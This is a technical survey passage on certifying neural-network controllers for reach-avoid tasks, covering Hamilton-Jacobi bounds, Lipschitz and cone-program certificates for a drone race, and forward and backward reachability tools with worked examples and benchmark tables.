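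DeepReach has the same weakness. *ConDR* (2026) notes that such solvers recover the exact value only as the residual goes to zero over the whole domain, and that a positive residual leads them to classify unsafe states as safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) finds that a network can satisfy the equation everywhere except at kinks, which occupy no volume, and still give values that are too optimistic there. Randomly sampled training states would almost never land on these kinks.

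*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated theorem prover to bound the residual over the whole domain, then retrains the network on any counterexamples. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) also retrains on counterexamples, but its value networks cover only safety, not reaching a goal.

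### Bounding the value from both sides

Tabbara and colleagues make the grid method sound by computing lower and upper bounds on V_γ that hold for every state in a cell, instead of estimating V_γ at grid points. A cell lies entirely inside the reach-avoid set if its lower bound is positive, and entirely outside if its upper bound is zero or negative.

For each cell and each control input, the program moves the cell's centre one step forward and draws a box around the result, with a radius of L_f times the cell's radius. The box contains every state the system can reach from the cell in one step. The lower bound assumes that the system lands in the worst cell that touches the box, and the upper bound assumes the best. Both also use the lowest or highest values that r and c can take within a cell. Repeated updates raise the lower bound and reduce the upper one. For γ < 1, the bounds are valid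 after every pass, so the user can stop at any time. The program then splits the cells it could not classify and repeats the calculation.

The one-dimensional system without its disturbance shows why this needs fine grids. Even with u = −1, a cell from −0.05 to 0.05 moves down by only about 0.01 in a step, so its box overlaps the cell. This overlap leaves open the possibility that the system stays in the cell forever, so the lower bound can't become positive, even though every state in the cell reaches the target. Around x = 0, a cell must be narrower than about 0.01 for all its states to be certain to leave it in one step.

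Tabbara and colleagues tested five systems on a laptop with 18 GB of memory. "Classified" in the table means proved to lie inside or outside the reach-avoid set.

| System | State variables | Run time | Share of state space classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 292 s | 97.7% |
| Dubins car, uniform grid without splitting | 3 | 2.9 s | at least 83% |
| Aircraft evasion | 3 | 1,301 s | 88.0% |
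| Point mass moving in a plane | 4 | 1,910 s | 94.3% |
| Kinematic bicycle | 5 | 64 s | 11.5% |

The Dubins car drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its grid had 120³ cells, and the share is calculated from the cell counts in the paper. ROCS 2.0, which also gives sound results, took 18 or 1,443 seconds on the car, depending on the resolution, and certified a smaller part of the reach-avoid set. A standard Hamilton-Jacobi solver took 8,046 seconds and gave no guarantee, but it solved a continuous-time version with a 25-second horizon, so the times are not strictly comparable. The bicycle's short run time does not show that the method is efficient, because the program ran out of memory at the next round of splitting.

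A positive lower bound on V_γ(x) also limits the arrival time. If the bound is v and r never exceeds r*, the system can reach the target within log(v/r*)/log γ steps. In the one-dimensional example, the exact value at x = 0 is 0.0004 with γ = 0.95 and r* = 1, so the limit is about 150 steps. The system needs 111 steps in the worst case.

These certificates cover a narrower problem than the drone race, because the model of Tabbara and colleagues has no disturbance and their experiments limit the control to a choice of at most nine inputs. Allowing more inputs could invalidate a proof that a cell lies outside the set, but not a proof that it lies inside. The method could include a disturbance by enlarging the boxes to cover every state the disturbance could produce, since the lower bound is already based on the worst landing place. But larger boxes touch more cells and would leave more of the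 state space unclassified at the same resolution.

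## How can a learned policy certify a set of starting states?

A trained value network is not a proof by itself, and the sound grid method worked poorly with five state variables. Li and colleagues avoid both problems by basing their proofs on the control network alone. They run the network once from a single state to get a plan, then prove that the plan works from every state in a small ball around that one. A badly trained network tends to produce a bad plan, for which the proof fails, but any proof that succeeds is valid regardless of how well the network was trained.

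One way to make the proof uses only Lipschitz constants and takes little computation. The other solves a series of small optimisation problems, which takes longer but can certify balls that the first method cannot.

### From one trajectory to a ball of starts

Let E be the ball of all states within a distance ε_x of a centre x̄(0). The calculation begins with the nominal trajectory, the path that the model predicts from the centre when the disturbance is zero:

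x̄(t+1) = f(x̄(t), ū(t), 0), where ū(t) = π(x̄(t))

The program records the inputs ū(0), ū(1) and so on, up to a certification horizon of T steps that the user chooses. It does not use the network after that.

A real trajectory starts somewhere else in E and meets disturbances, but it receives the recorded inputs:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), ū(t), d(t)), with |d(t)| ≤ ε_d

Let Δ(t) be a bound on its distance from the nominal trajectory, so that Δ(0) = ε_x. The distance after one more step has two sources. The two trajectories were in different states, which accounts for at most L_x·Δ(t), where L_x is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the state. One of them also met a disturbance, which accounts for at most L_d·ε_d, where L_d is the constant with respect to the disturbance. Hence

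Δ(t+1) = L_x·Δ(t) + L_d·ε_d

and after t steps

Δ(t) = L_xᵗ·ε_x + L_d·ε_d·(1 + L_x + … + L_xᵗ⁻¹)

Every state that the system could occupy at step t lies within Δ(t) of x̄(t). The functions r and c, which mark the target set and the constraint set, also have Lipschitz constants, L_r and L_c. At every possible state, r and c are therefore at least

r_low(t) = r(x̄(t)) − L_r·Δ(t) and c_low(t) = c(x̄(t)) − L_c·Δ(t)

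Putting these into the discounted reach-avoid measure gives a number that is no greater than the true value V_γ at any state in E:

V_low = max over t ≤ T of min{ γᵗ·r_low(t), min γ^τ·c_low(τ) over τ = 0, …, t }

If V_low is positive, V_γ is positive throughout E, and so E ⊆ R. The discount factor doesn't affect the sign, so the check is whether there is a step at which r_low is positive, with c_low positive at that step and all earlier ones. This requires every trajectory to be in the target at the same step, although the reach-avoid property allows them to reach it at different steps.

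A successful plan implies that a suitable policy exists, although the plan's recorded inputs depend only on the time and the definition of R asks for a policy that chooses the input from the current state. Let the rank of a state be the smallest number of steps within which some controller can guarantee arrival. If a plan works within T steps, its starting state has rank at most T. From any state of positive rank, some input leads to a state of lower rank whatever the disturbance. A policy that always picks such an input depends only on the current state, and it arrives when the rank reaches zero.

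*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses "certificate" in another sense, for a continuous function of the state that proves safety wherever the function is zero or positive. One such function covers a whole region, whereas a certificate in Li and colleagues' sense is a calculation that must be repeated for each ball.

### The calculation in one dimension

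In the one-dimensional example, L_x = 1.01, L_d = 0.01, ε_d = 0.5 and L_r = L_c = 1. Take the network that always outputs u = −1, and let E be the interval from −0.55 to −0.45, which is the ball of radius 0.05 around −0.5. With g = 1.01ᵗ, the formulas become

x̄(t) = 1 − 1.5g and Δ(t) = 0.05g + 0.5(g − 1)

| Step | Nominal state | Deviation Δ | r_low | c_low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | 0.050 | −0.550 | 1.450 |
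| 25 | −0.924 | 0.205 | −0.282 | 0.871 |
| 46 | −1.371 | 0.369 | 0.001 | 0.260 |
| 50 | −1.467 | 0.405 | 0.062 | 0.129 |
| 53 | −1.542 | 0.432 | 0.110 | 0.026 |
| 54 | −1.567 | 0.441 | 0.126 | −0.008 |

At step 50, every trajectory from E lies between about −1.87 and −1.06. That range is inside the target and above −2, and c_low has been positive since the start, so E ⊆ R. Any step from 46 to 53 would work. Before step 46, the slowest trajectory may not have reached the target, and from step 54 the fastest may have fallen below −2. A horizon of 30 steps would be too short, so the program would reject the interval even though all its states are good.

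At step 50, the disturbance accounts for 0.32 of the 0.405 deviation, and the width of E for only 0.08. The bound is exact in this example, because the trajectories from −0.55 under a constant d = −0.5 and from −0.45 under a constant d = +0.5 reach the two ends of the range. If the certificate misses any good starts, it is therefore because it uses one list of inputs and one arrival time for the whole ball.

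It misses many of them. Take a single start x(0), which is a ball of radius zero, and allow any list of recorded inputs. The inputs shift all the possible trajectories by the same amount, so at step t the possible states always span an interval of width g − 1. To fit between −2 and −1, this interval must be narrower than 1, which requires g < 2. Its upper end must also be below −1. Even under the strongest downward input, the upper end is at

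0.5 − (0.5 − x(0))·g

and this is below −1 only if (0.5 − x(0))·g > 1.5. With g < 2, that requires x(0) < −0.25. So no network, however well trained, can supply a plan that certifies a ball centred at or above −0.25, although the true reach-avoid set extends to 0.5.

The same argument works for a ball of radius ε_x only if its centre is below −0.25 − 2.5ε_x. With a radius of 0.05, the centre must be below −0.375, so the certified balls together reach up to about −0.33. Smaller balls move this upper edge towards −0.25 but never past it.

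Feedback removes the limit, even with a common arrival time. The controller that switches direction at −1.2 succeeds from x = 0 because it gives different inputs to the fast and slow trajectories, which a recorded list of inputs cannot do.

### Second-order cone programs

The Lipschitz calculation describes the possible states at each step by a single number, so it treats them as a ball even when they form a long, thin shape. The resulting bound gets looser as the horizon grows. Li and colleagues model each axis of a drone as a double integrator, in which acceleration changes the velocity and velocity changes the position. With a time step of 0.1 s, for example, the Lipschitz constant of one axis is 1.051. The table shows the factor by which an initial error can grow.

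| Steps | Growth according to the Lipschitz bound | Largest actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 4.48 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 148 | 10.1 |

An error in velocity adds the same amount to the position error at every step, so the actual error grows almost linearly. The Lipschitz bound applies the worst case for a single step to every step, so it grows by a factor of 1.051 each time.

The second method of Li and colleagues describes the possible states more precisely. It uses second-order cone programs, which minimise a linear function under linear constraints and limits on the lengths of vectors. Solvers can find the global minimum of such a program efficiently.

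The user first replaces the target set with a surrogate inside it, a polytope described by linear inequalities. A second surrogate lies inside the constraint set. Its inequalities may be linear or quadratic, of the form

½xᵀQx + qᵀx + b > 0

where the matrix Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that the function never curves downward in any direction. Because both surrogates lie inside the original sets, a proof for the surrogates also holds for the originals.

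Next, the user bounds the dynamics from above and below by linear functions. The unknowns of each program are the start, the disturbances and the later states. The start must lie within ε_x of the centre, each disturbance must lie within its bound, and each later state must lie between the two linear functions of the previous state. The states at step t that satisfy all these conditions form an outer approximation of the reachable states.

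The solver then minimises the left-hand side of each inequality over that approximation. If every minimum is positive, every possible state satisfies every inequality. Checking the inequalities separately gives the same result as checking them together, because each must hold at every possible state.

In the drone race, the target gives six inequalities, the funnel gives four, and the air below the rival's propellers gives one. Each inequality requires one minimisation, so there are eleven per step. The required separation also depends on the height difference, so a twelfth optimisation first finds the largest possible difference, which is then treated as a constant. Over the 16 steps from 0 to 15, one ball requires at most 192 optimisation problems.

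The constraint function for avoiding the rival is a squared distance minus a constant. It curves upward, so its minimum over a convex set is easy to find, even though the permitted region has a hole in it, which usually makes an optimisation problem hard. A requirement to stay inside a disc would be less convenient because its function curves downward. The user would have to replace the disc with a polygon inside it, such as a regular octagon, which keeps 90% of the area.

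The same constraint shows how a ball can fail the first check and pass the second. Suppose that at some step the drones are 0.6 m apart on the nominal trajectory, at equal heights, and that Δ = 0.05. The constraint function is then 0.6² − 0.2 = 0.16. A squared distance changes faster when the distance is larger, so a Lipschitz constant that holds for separations of up to 2 m must be about 5.7. Subtracting 5.7 × 0.05 leaves about −0.12, so the Lipschitz method rejects the ball. Within the ball, however, the drones are always at least 0.53 m apart, and their heights differ by at most 0.07 m. The cone program finds that the function is always at least 0.066, so the constraint holds.

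Li and colleagues claim only that the cone programs can be tighter under two conditions: the surrogates match the original sets exactly, and the approximation of the possible states lies inside the Lipschitz ball. The drone model is linear, so the upper and lower bounds on its dynamics can coincide and the approximation can be exact. The highway car's motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, so linear bounds have to allow for the curvature of these functions. If the heading can differ from its nominal value by 0.1 radians, the linear approximation of the sine is off by up to 0.005, and a proof that ignored such errors would be unsound.

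On the one-dimensional example, the cone programs give exactly the same numbers as the Lipschitz calculation. They also leave the limit at −0.25, because they use the same recorded inputs and common arrival time.

### Results on the highway and in the drone race

Li and colleagues tested the method on the twelve-dimensional drone race and the ten-dimensional highway problem. They used balls of radius 0.1 and horizons of 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the cars. For comparison, they trained networks with three constrained reinforcement learning methods, which maximise a sum of rewards while limiting constraint violations. DDPG-L and SAC-L penalise violations by an adjustable amount, and CPO (constrained policy optimisation) restricts each policy update. CPO did not converge on the drone race.

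The table shows the share of sampled starts from which each network reached the target safely under random disturbances, as reported by Li and colleagues.

| Task and source of the starts | DDPG-L | SAC-L | CPO | Reach-avoid network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, a large bounded set | 0.5716 | 0.7291 | – | 0.7655 |
| Drones, learned reach-avoid set | 0.6276 | 0.8006 | – | 0.8889 |
| Drones, set certified by cone programs | 0.9673 | 0.9948 | – | 1.0000 |
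| Highway, a large bounded set | 0.7512 | 0.6343 | 0.5552 | 0.8782 |
| Highway, learned reach-avoid set | 0.9430 | 0.9149 | 0.9566 | 0.9924 |
| Highway, set certified by cone programs | 0.9111 | 0.8850 | 0.9451 | 1.0000 |

On the highway, all three rival networks did slightly worse when started from the certified set than from the learned one, so the certified starts are not simply the easy ones.

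The large bounded set gives the fairest comparison between the training methods because it wasn't selected using the reach-avoid network. On that set, the reach-avoid network's success rate was less than four percentage points higher than SAC-L's on the drones and almost thirteen points higher than DDPG-L's on the highway. Some starts in the set may be impossible for any controller, so these rates don't show how close the networks came to the best possible result.

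Random disturbances are a weak test of a worst-case claim, so the rate of 1.0000 adds little to the proof.

Li and colleagues also flew two Crazyflie drones, small quadrotors common in research, from 50 starting states sampled from the certified set. The trailing drone eventually overtook its rival from all 50. In the two flights they illustrate, the trailing drone started 0.3 m and 0.1 m behind the rival and was moving at 0.7 m/s, while the rival was moving at 0.3 m/s.

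A few flights ended in crashes, and Li and colleagues excluded these as outliers. They attribute the crashes to low batteries and to failures of the Vicon motion-capture system when natural light disturbed its cameras. The exclusion is reasonable in a test of the control method, since the model includes neither batteries nor cameras, but it means that "50 out of 50" does not estimate how often the whole system completes the task. Even if no flights had been excluded, 50 successes in 50 independent trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 6%.

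The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the drone flies through the gate. The drone reaches the target once it is ahead of its rival, faster and close to the centre line, at any distance from the gate. The funnel constraint, which is meant to guide the drone through the opening, stops applying at that point. A drone that overtakes two metres before the gate could therefore meet every certified condition and still miss the opening.

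### The proof covers the recorded inputs

All these tests ran the network in feedback, which the proof does not cover, so a failure would not have contradicted the theorem. But a failure in simulation with the recorded inputs would have revealed a bug or a wrong constant.

The Lipschitz calculation can be extended to the network in feedback. Let L_π be the Lipschitz constant of the network and L_u that of the dynamics with respect to the input. Two trajectories in different states now also receive different inputs, so the recursion becomes

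Δ(t+1) = (L_x + L_u·L_π)·Δ(t) + L_d·ε_d

A positive result then proves that the network itself succeeds from every state in E, that is, E ⊆ R(π). The network that always outputs −1 has L_π = 0, so the calculation for the interval around −0.5 already proves this stronger claim.

For most networks, this bound is very loose. The double integrator with a time step of 0.1 s has L_u = 0.1, so if L_π = 10, the growth factor rises from 1.05 to 2.05 per step, and the bound for a ball of radius 0.1 reaches nearly 5,000 after 15 steps. The sum also counts feedback as pushing trajectories apart even when it pulls them together. The stabilising controller in the one-dimensional example has L_π = 2, which gives a factor of 1.03, although near zero it brings trajectories 1% closer together at each step.

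More precise methods track how the network's output depends on the state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses Taylor models, which are polynomials with a bounded error, to compute reachable sets for systems that include neural controllers. These sets are differentiable, so they can also serve as a training objective for the controller.

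Recording the inputs avoids this difficulty, but the deviation bound still grows at every step whenever L_x is above 1, so a plan that reaches the goal in fewer steps is easier to certify. A low discount factor, which favours early arrival, can therefore help with certification as well as training.

*Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides that covers this work, describes the method as "conservative by design". *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recorded inputs but estimates the deviation from sampled trajectories, so the guarantee is probabilistic rather than certain.

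The slides also cover the risk of distributional shift, where a network trained in advance meets states unlike those in its training. The shift cannot make a certificate false as long as the model and the disturbance bound hold, because the network would produce a poor plan and the check would reject it. A drone that flies under feedback lacks this protection, because nothing checks the inputs the network computes later.

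### Covering a region, or checking during flight

Li and colleagues propose using the certificates offline to cover a region with balls, or online to test the ball around the drone's measured state during flight.

The computation time for testing one ball grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and the length of the horizon, but covering the whole set can take too many balls. In twelve dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹², so covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 7.5 × 10¹¹ balls. The actual number is higher because balls can't fill a cube without overlapping. Placing the centres on a regular grid takes 18 balls per axis, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ in total.

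Li and colleagues report that both certificates run in real time, at 10 Hz. At that rate, ten balls a second, checking even the lower number of balls would take one computer about 2,400 years. Covering a unit cube in the ten dimensions of the highway problem takes at least 3.9 × 10⁹ balls, or 12 years. Doubling the radius in twelve dimensions divides the number of balls by 4,096, but larger balls are more likely to fail.

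Certifying a single ball therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality, but mapping the whole reach-avoid set does not. Mapping a slice of the set is still practical. If ten of the twelve variables are fixed, 64 balls cover a square metre of horizontal positions, which takes about six seconds. The results don't apply to starts where the other variables, such as the rival's speed, differ from their fixed values by more than the balls allow. To test a network from certified starts, the user can draw states at random and keep those whose balls pass, without having to cover the set.

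Online use doesn't require the cover because the drone needs an answer only for its current state. The radius of 0.1 also allows for some measurement error, but it limits the combined size of all twelve errors, with positions in metres and velocities in metres per second. If all twelve were equally large, each would have to stay below 0.029, which is about 3 cm for a position and 3 cm/s for a velocity.

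Once a ball has passed the check, the drone can follow the recorded inputs to the target without further checks, but it would then ignore any new measurements. To use them, it could compute a new plan from each measurement while keeping the recorded plan in reserve. The new plan replaces the old one if it passes the check and reaches the target no later than the old one would. Otherwise, the drone continues with the old plan, which is still valid. Without the condition on arrival time, the drone could keep replacing its plans and never reach the target. With this rule, the drone always has a proven plan to follow, provided that each check finishes before the next input is due.

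## How do reachable sets verify a fixed controller?

Forward reachability analysis computes where a given network can take a machine from a set of starting states. The analysis keeps the network in the control loop throughout, so a successful analysis proves that the onboard network succeeds from every start in E (E ⊆ R(π)), which a recorded list of inputs does not establish.

The computation is a recursion. Let X₀ be E, and let Xₜ be the set of states that the system can occupy at step t. Then

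Xₜ₊₁ = all values of f(x, π(x), d), for x in Xₜ and d within its bound

Hu and colleagues' Reach-SDP checks that none of the sets from X₀ to X_N touches the unsafe states and that X_N lies inside the target. Every trajectory from X₀ must therefore be in the target at the same step, N.

For most systems, nobody can compute these sets exactly. Wang and colleagues, who developed the tool POLAR-Express, point out that exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, so no algorithm can answer every such question. Tools therefore replace each Xₜ with an outer approximation, a simple shape that contains it, and compute the next step from that shape. The check stays sound, but the approximation includes states that the system cannot occupy, and these lead to more such states at the next step. If enough build up, the approximation includes an unsafe state or extends beyond the target,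 and the tool returns "unknown" even though the controller works.

### Where the error comes from

With the stabilising controller u = −clip(2x, −1, 1) and no disturbance, u = −2x everywhere in E = [−0.5, 0.5]. The next state is then 0.99x, so the interval shrinks to [−0.495, 0.495].

A simple analysis handles the network and the physics separately. It correctly finds that the network's output lies between −1 and 1, then combines every state with every output. The worst combination, x = 0.5 with u = +1, gives 0.505 + 0.01 = 0.515, so the computed interval is [−0.515, 0.515]. The system has contracted, but the computed interval has grown because the analysis used an output of +1 at x = 0.5, where the network actually outputs −1. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) makes the general objection that, outside pathological examples, a controller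 does not apply both extremes of its range at the same state.

The error compounds, so after 50 steps the computed interval is [−1.47, 1.47], while the true one is about [−0.30, 0.30]. At step 70 the computed interval extends past −2, and the analysis can no longer rule out a violation, even though the system never leaves [−0.5, 0.5]. Starting from a smaller interval only delays this, because the computed width still grows, at first by 3% a step, exactly as in the Lipschitz calculation for the same controller.

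The shape used to approximate the sets can add further error, called the wrapping effect. Suppose a tool stores every set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the dynamics rotate the state. A square turned by 45° needs a box with sides 1.41 times as long. A turn of 0.1 radians per step lengthens the box's sides by a factor of 1.095 per step, so after 30 steps they are about 15 times their original length, although the true set has rotated without growing.

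### What each method keeps of the dependence

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. In the example, x = 0.5a with a between −1 and 1. The network's output is then −a, and the next state is 0.505a − 0.01a = 0.495a. This result is exact because the state and the control share the variable a, so their terms partly cancel. If the tool gave the control a fresh variable b, the next state would be 0.505a + 0.01b, and the bound would again be 0.515. Zonotopes also avoid wrapping under rotation, since the tool can rotate each vector exactly. Nonlinear dynamics produce terms such as a², which an ordinary zonotope can only cover by adding a new variable. The tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can keep such terms.

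A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. POLAR-Express writes the polynomial in terms of the starting state x₀. For starting states in [−0.5, 0.5], the state after t steps is 0.99ᵗ·x₀, so the error interval has zero width. A wider set of starting states extends past the clip function's bends at −0.5 and 0.5. No polynomial matches the function exactly across these bends, so the error interval covers the difference.

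Wang and colleagues distinguish methods that bound the range of the states from methods that bound the function mapping starting states to later states. Bounding the function shows which start leads to which state, not just which states are possible at step t, so each state's dependence on its start is kept from one step to the next. This helps most with large starting sets, strongly nonlinear dynamics and long horizons, but polynomials in many variables take a lot of computation.

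Semidefinite relaxations describe each neuron by quadratic conditions. The equation y = max(0, z) holds exactly when y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy. Hu and colleagues add a condition for each pair of neurons, which requires the difference between their outputs to have the same sign as the difference between their inputs and to be no larger. Their method, Reach-SDP, then searches for the weighted sum of all these conditions that gives the tightest bound on the next state. The individual conditions are exact, but combining them in a weighted sum loses precision. The method encloses the next states in a polytope, and the user has to choose which directions its faces point in. Good directions are hard to find in high dimensions, where ellipsoids scale better.

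Linear bound propagation replaces each neuron by two straight lines, one below its output and one above. Suppose that x ranges over [−0.6, 0.6]. One of the controller's two neurons computes ReLU(2x + 1), and its input z = 2x + 1 runs from −0.2 to 2.2. Over this range, the chord 0.917(z + 0.2) lies on or above the ReLU function, and the line αz lies on or below it for any slope α between 0 and 1. Similar lines for the other neuron, with suitable slopes, give

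−1.83x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −1.83x + 0.1

These bounds leave u uncertain by 0.2, but they capture the fact that u falls as x rises. The next state therefore lies between 0.992x − 0.001 and 0.992x + 0.001, and so within [−0.596, 0.596], which in this case is the exact range. Treating the state and control separately gives an upper bound of 0.616.

For a network with many layers, the program starts from the output and substitutes the lines layer by layer until only the input remains (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Any choice of the slopes α is sound, so the program can adjust them to tighten the result.

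A faster method can be more useful than a tighter one. The linear bounds of Everett and colleagues are looser than those of Reach-SDP on the same set, but they take far less time to compute. They used some of the time saved to split the starting set into pieces, and report that this reduced the excess size fivefold in 1/150 of the computing time. They also applied the method to a system with 270 state variables.

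### How splitting recovers precision

Even the crudest analysis, which treats state and control as independent, gives tighter bounds on smaller pieces. If we cut [−0.5, 0.5] into k equal pieces and analyze each one this way, the union of the results is ±(0.495 + 0.02/k). The bound is 0.515 with one piece, 0.505 with two, and 0.5 with four. Four pieces are therefore enough to prove that the system without a disturbance never leaves [−0.5, 0.5].

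If the disturbance of up to 0.5 is added back, the true next interval is exactly [−0.5, 0.5], and the crude bound with k pieces is 0.5 + 0.02/k. There is no margin for the extra 0.02/k, so no number of pieces is enough. Linear bounds prove the result without any splitting.

The verifier α,β-CROWN uses branch-and-bound, which splits a box only when it can't settle the question on the whole box. It first uses gradients to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds over the box. If these are inconclusive, it cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half, until it has proved the property on every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. To choose where to cut, it can multiply the bound's slope along each axis by the box's width along that axis, and split the axis with the largest product. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a graphics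 processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

That number is soon used up in high dimensions, since four pieces per axis make almost 17 million in twelve.

Splitting the starting set also doesn't reduce uncertainty that arises later. For example, suppose the one-dimensional system starts from the single state x = 0, which can't be split, and its controller applies −1 above −1.2 and +1 otherwise. By step 60, the disturbance has spread the possible states over the range from −1.23 to −0.41. An analysis that uses one range of inputs for the whole set must then allow +1 at every state, including −0.41, so its upper bound on the state rises instead of falling. The proof fails, although every trajectory is inside the target at step 111. If the analysis instead splits the set at −1.2 from step 60 onwards, it can use the exact input on each side, and the proof succeeds. Splitting at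 intermediate steps is one of the main ideas of CLIPPER.

### CLIPPER and the competition problems

CLIPPER uses linear bounds for the physics as well as the network. For a term such as speed × cos(heading), an ordinary network verifier bounds the cosine and the product separately. CLIPPER treats the whole term as one function of two variables. It computes lower and upper bounds on the term at the points of a grid, then places one plane below all the lower bounds and another above all the upper bounds. These planes have the same form as the bounds on the neurons, so the program can link all the time steps into one graph and express a later state in terms of the starting state and the disturbances.

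By default, CLIPPER saves time by drawing a new box at every step. It carries the linear bounds across several steps only where the check on the boxes fails. It can then split either a state at any step or the input range of a neuron, choosing the split with the largest estimated effect. On the competition problems, it never split a neuron's input range. In one of these problems, only seven of the network's 500 neurons could switch between zero and positive output within the first computed sets, so most of the error came from the physics.

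Akinwande and colleagues compared making cuts at any step with making them only at the start. On each of two problems, with 96 pieces, cutting at any step gave a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller and took 15% to 25% longer.

In the ARCH-COMP competition, research groups run verification software on shared problems. Its 2025 category for neural-network controllers has 12 instances. In four of them, the specification appears to be false because simulated trajectories violated it, so Akinwande and colleagues recorded only the time to compute the reachable sets. Counting these computations as solutions, CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, CORA eight, immrax seven, and OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach four each.

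The table gives run times in seconds for the eight instances whose specifications hold. A dash means the tool was inconclusive, and "n/s" means it does not support the problem.

| Instance | State variables | Must | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | stay safe | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Cart with rotating actuator (TORA 1) | 4 | stay safe | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
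| Attitude control | 6 | stay safe | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | n/s |
| Unicycle | 4 | reach | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | reach and stay safe | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | n/s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | reach and stay safe | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | n/s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | stay safe | – | – | – | n/s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | reach | – | – | – | n/s |

CLIPPER solved ten instances and CORA solved eight, but only six of CLIPPER's results and five of CORA's were proofs. Only the two navigation problems have both a goal and an obstacle, although the paper describes all 12 instances as reach-avoid problems. CORA was three times as fast as CLIPPER on one navigation problem and 14 times as fast on the other.

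On both navigation problems and the unicycle, the reachable set turns with the vehicle's heading. CLIPPER stores each set as a box, which fits a turned set loosely (the wrapping effect), so it needs more splitting. CORA's zonotopes can turn with the set, which Akinwande and colleagues call the likely reason for its advantage. However, CORA was inconclusive on attitude control and on a twelve-variable airplane model, one of the instances with a false specification. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to CORA's set representation, which requires more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow.

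The two navigation problems differ only in how the network was trained. The second network was trained adversarially, which makes its outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input. CLIPPER certified it eight times as fast as the ordinary network, and CORA certified it 36 times as fast. CORA's speedup is larger than the difference in speed between the two tools.

Some failures have causes other than the number of state variables. Verification fails on spacecraft docking, which has only four state variables and linear dynamics. The bounds on the network may be the cause, because the network has 512 curved activation functions and the starting set is wide, with each position coordinate anywhere from 70 to 106.

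These problems are easier in some respects than the drone race against a rival. Of the eight instances in the table, only the unicycle has a disturbance, which changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001. The unicycle's starting set is also small, 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in heading and speed.

The times don't show how the tools would rank in the competition. Its problems run in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues used discrete versions that advance in fixed steps along the current rate of change. They adapted the rival tools to these versions and ran the tests themselves. They also checked the tools' settings against the developers' and reran CORA after finding that its problem-specific settings were missing. CORA crashed on cruise control with its developers' setting, so its 60.4 seconds come from a different setting.

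The TORA 1 result also does not match its published description. The paper specifies steps of one second and requires the cart's position to stay between −2 and 2. From the centre of the stated starting set, the printed equations put the cart at −2.65 after three steps. The controller cannot prevent this, because the control input takes four steps to affect the cart's position. The system as printed therefore violates the specification, and the certified runs presumably used other settings.

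Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on a car that uses camera images to brake for an obstacle. A second network simulates the images. An earlier analysis had divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. They settled 1,105 of these with a simple argument about stopping distance, because in those cells the car would stop in time even if the controller never braked. They settled another 11 by analysing the network, for a total of 1,116. The image experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

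### Working backwards from the target

Backward analysis finds the states that lead to a given set. The states that must land in the set after t steps form its must-set, and those that may land there form its may-set. In the one-dimensional example with u = −1, the one-step must-set of the target (−2, −1) is about (−1.965, −0.985), and the may-set is slightly larger, (−1.975, −0.975).

An analyst needs an inner approximation of the target's must-set to prove that the system reaches the target. Proving safety requires an outer approximation of the may-set of the unsafe states, because the analyst has to exclude every state that could lead to a collision. Akinwande and colleagues call these approximations inner sets and outer sets in their work on FABRIC.

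Running a network backwards is hard because different inputs can give the same output. For example, the stabilising controller outputs −1 at every state from 0.5 upwards, so an output of −1 doesn't determine the state. Everett and colleagues gave an early method for computing states that are guaranteed to lead to the target, and FABRIC handles nonlinear dynamics.

For an outer set, the program describes the network and the dynamics with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables, such as whether a neuron is on. It then finds the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the system could enter the unsafe set. The first pass covers the whole operating range, so the bounds on the dynamics are loose. The resulting box is smaller, so the program recomputes the bounds over that box and solves the problem again, repeating this until the box stops shrinking. On a medium-sized unicycle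 network, this gave a set 40 times smaller than that of the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP, and took 125 seconds instead of 4,981. For attitude control, the set was almost 3,000 times smaller. The earlier tool often hit its time limit on these problems, which explains part of the difference.

To find an inner set, the program picks a candidate and then tries to verify it. In the variant that did best in most tests, it samples states from an outer set, keeps those that lead to the target and fits the largest possible box among them. A forward analysis then checks that every state in the box leads to the target. If the box includes states that don't, the check fails and the program tries again, so a poor sample can't produce a false certificate. BURNS, an earlier tool, found larger inner sets on the cart problem but none of positive volume on the unicycle or attitude control problems.

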